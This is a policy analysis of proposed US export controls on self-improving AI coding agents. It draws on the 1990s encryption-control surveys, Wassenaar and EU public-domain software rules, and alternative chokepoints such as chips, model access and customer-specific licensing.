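Model weights are much larger than program code. At two bytes per parameter, the 35 billion parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B take up about 70 gigabytes, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. A 20,000-line program with 50 characters per line takes up about 1 megabyte, which is about 1/70,000 the size of the Qwen model and fits in an email attachment.

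Weights are large enough to give their owner a chance to stop a theft. A limit on how fast data can leave a data center, like the one in the AI diffusion framework, can slow the copying of 2 terabytes but would barely affect a 1-megabyte file.

The hypothetical rule on runnable files would leave papers uncontrolled, so a foreign programmer may not need the file. They could learn the technique from a paper and write new code, probably with a coding model's help. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's most useful changes take only a sentence to describe. By contrast, rebuilding a trained model's weights from a paper would require paying for the training again.

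Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that developers usually share the algorithms behind AI models as open source because every AI system is built on them. Brockmann adds that export authorities can rarely see software transfers, so they may need special audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Authorities can feasibly investigate a company this way if it has records to inspect, but it is much harder to investigate thousands of strangers who copied a repository.

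### What the encryption surveys found

Opponents of the 1990s encryption controls had better data on foreign availability than anyone has for agents. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in a December 1997 version of the survey. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the 805 used one of five strong ciphers, and the researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

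The survey had limits. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. The researchers found products by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, so they could show that a product existed but not how many people used it. The count included hardware as well as software.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) write in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* that the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". The survey data can't establish that, because a count of existing products cannot show how many there would have been without the controls. The count does show that a determined buyer abroad had plenty of choice.

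There is some evidence that the controls affected less determined users. Hoffman and colleagues quote the government's summary of a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, so weak defaults could keep much traffic readable even though stronger products were on sale.

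An export rule on agents would have no such advantage, because the foreign users who worry the government would look for a better agent. A military laboratory, for example, would not settle for a weak agent just because it came with other software.

Delay may matter more for agents than it did for encryption, though. A strong cipher obtained in 1999 would protect messages for years, while a coding agent can fall behind within months. If American developers kept releasing better agents at home, a rule that delayed the export of each one by six months would keep foreign users permanently that far behind. This would work only if Americans led in agent code and could share new versions without a copy leaking abroad, and the published systems show little sign of such a lead.

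The surveys also recorded a commercial cost. A 1998 advisory report reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues describes Brokat, a German company that could offer banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In about four years, Brokat grew to 250 employees and won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but it got the company into a business where it could sell much else.

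### The rules in other countries

An American rule on published agent code would have no counterpart in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on export controls. Its members agree on lists of items to control, and each country applies them through its own law. The arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) begins with a General Software Note that exempts software "in the public domain". An older copy of the *General Software Note* defines this as software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. This test is nearly the same as the one in section 734.7 of the EAR.

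The European Union has copied the note into its own list. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the note "overrides any control" on software in nine of the list's ten categories, all except the nuclear one. If the EU added an entry for self-improving agents to its computer category, the entry would cover private code but not code in public repositories.

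The note's public domain provision applies even to encryption software, unlike its provision for software on general retail sale. Privacy International's *Open-source software* concludes that the Wassenaar list does not control any open-source software, including encryption software in the public domain.

In 1991 COCOM, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, decided to allow exports of mass-market and public domain encryption software. Most members adopted the change, but the United States kept its own rules, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005). American programmers then needed permission to post code that programmers in some allied countries could give away.

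To get other countries to adopt a similar rule, the United States would need two changes to the Wassenaar lists: an entry describing the agents and an exception to the General Software Note for that entry. The WTO, the world trade body, describes the Wassenaar Arrangement as a group of 42 states that decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. According to the European Commission (2025), Russia's behavior since its invasion of Ukraine has made it difficult for such groups to reach agreement. Wassenaar members still approved list changes in December 2025, but they would be unlikely to reach consensus on an American proposal aimed partly at Russian users.

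Governments can also agree on controls without Russia. In May 2025 all EU member states told the Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items, and the Commission added those items to the EU list that autumn. The United States could ask the EU, Britain, Japan and others to control agent code in the same way. They would have to agree that the code was dangerous and that published software should lose an exemption they have long given it. Their courts and constitutions might also limit what they could do.

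Even complete success would leave large gaps, because groups in China and Saudi Arabia have already published self-improving agents, and neither country appears in the membership list on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page.

ECRA's statement of policy in the U.S. Code calls on the United States to take "all the necessary steps" to get other governments to adopt and enforce the controls consistently. It also requires the government to keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership. These provisions don't forbid a US-only rule, but they give officials who oppose one a good argument.

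### How much delay could a rule buy?

The best practical argument for a rule is that delay has some value even if the code eventually spreads. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which criticizes the June 2026 order against Anthropic, concedes that an export control "can buy friction and time". Defenders could use that time to repair software before attackers could test it with a new agent.

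How long an export rule would delay foreign users depends on the quickest way around it. Suppose an American company keeps a new agent private because it can't get a license to post it. Suppose also that a copy would leak after six months, a foreign group would build something as good after four, and a programmer could rebuild the agent from the company's paper in three weeks. The rule would then delay foreign users by three weeks. If the company also withheld the paper, the delay would be four months, but a rule that made companies withhold papers would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

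A rule could have a stronger effect on large companies. They have lawyers, government contracts and much to lose, and Anthropic complied with its letter within hours. Such a company might never release an agent that needed a license. This would matter most if one of them had an internal agent far better than anything public and planned to give it away. Outsiders cannot tell how likely that is. A company with a large lead already has a commercial reason to keep its agent private. Many well-documented public agents also come from university groups, which a rule would deter less predictably.

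The effect of a rule also depends on which foreign users it targets. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups rely more on what is public. A rule would therefore hinder the best-equipped adversaries least. It might hinder a small criminal group for a while, but the group needs only one working copy, and an export rule does little about criminals inside the United States. The article argues that developers should instead assess each model's danger and restrict only the riskiest to vetted researchers.

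Critics reply that work and users would move abroad. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* notes that people on several continents often maintain the same open-source project. If the American maintainers of an agent needed a license for each release, the others could copy the last public version to a server in Canada and continue there. Foreign users would still have the agent, but the project would lose its American contributors if they needed a license to send it a patch.

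Users might follow. Another article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world toward Chinese models without slowing China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese companies could profit from this shift by giving away the weights, selling related products and services, and benefiting from users' dependence.

The June order is the nearest recent test, but it is weaker evidence than critics suggest. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost. That is plausible, but 18 days is too short to show a lasting shift. Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) says the reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while people could find similar capabilities elsewhere. But the government withdrew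 the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, so foreign availability may not have been the reason.

The predictions about models apply even more strongly to agent code, because a few programmers can take over development of an open-source agent, while a Chinese company needs many chips to replace an American model. Brokat's history suggests that foreign firms will also use an American restriction in their marketing. On the present evidence, a rule might be worth its drawbacks for an unreleased agent that showed exceptional ability in tests, but not for self-improving agents as a class.

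### Chips, private files and named customers

Khawam argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints". The loss of control is fully true of agent code too, since its files are smaller and easier to copy. A chokepoint is harder to find for agent code, because anyone with a laptop can write an agent and the code contains nothing scarce that the government could withhold. But an agent needs a model and computers to run on, and export law can cover some of those without requiring anyone to get permission to publish.

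Advanced chips are the clearest chokepoint because few countries can make the equipment that produces them. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment to the United States and 24 percent each to Europe and Japan. A few allied governments can therefore limit the supply of chips, which they cannot do with agent code.

Chip controls would hinder the search for a better agent more than the use of a finished one. The search calls a model many times to write and test new versions, so a laboratory short of chips could run fewer searches at once. But a person who downloads the finished agent can skip the search, and needs far too few chips to be affected by the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

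Better agents could make chip controls less effective. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers overrate chip controls as open-weight models mature and developers get better at organizing agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine supports that view, because it greatly improved a fixed model's programming scores without further training. This result does not show that agent code can replace training in general, and a country with more chips could still train a stronger model and run more copies of it.

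American policy on chips has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China while Congress was considering tighter limits on remote access to computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this as sending mixed signals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single point of control, citing a fast-growing grey market in chips. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to running models.

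Limiting access to running models would affect agents that depend on a closed model. If the model's owner cuts off a customer, the agent is useless until the customer connects it to another model. That could be an open-weight model, with some loss of performance. BIS's authority to require a license for access to running models is still in dispute, but a company can refuse customers without an export rule. Anthropic's July 2026 proposals combined tighter chip controls with action against large-scale copying of models and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

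BIS can also control unpublished weights and agent code by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List or sending a letter to a particular company. Congress could give it more explicit powers. Cremean describes a 2024 bill, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, that would have let BIS control exports of "covered" AI systems. A license makes sense for a private sale because the seller knows the buyer, and BIS can approve a bank in Germany while refusing a military supplier in China. The license requirement also gives owners of weights a reason to guard the files, which are hard to steal quickly. For code, the requirement would depend more on the owner's discipline, and the owner could still escape it by publishing the code.

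Export law can also restrict help to specific users. Section 744.6 already restricts American support for certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence activities, even when the code is public. An expert who adapts an agent to a laboratory's own models and tools may help the laboratory more than the public files do, and knows who the client is. Brockmann describes related "catch-all" controls in other countries, which can apply to unlisted software going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is not under such an embargo, so those controls would not generally cover its conventional forces. Brockmann suggests that governments extend the military controls to more high-risk destinations and users, which they could do without changing how they treat public code.
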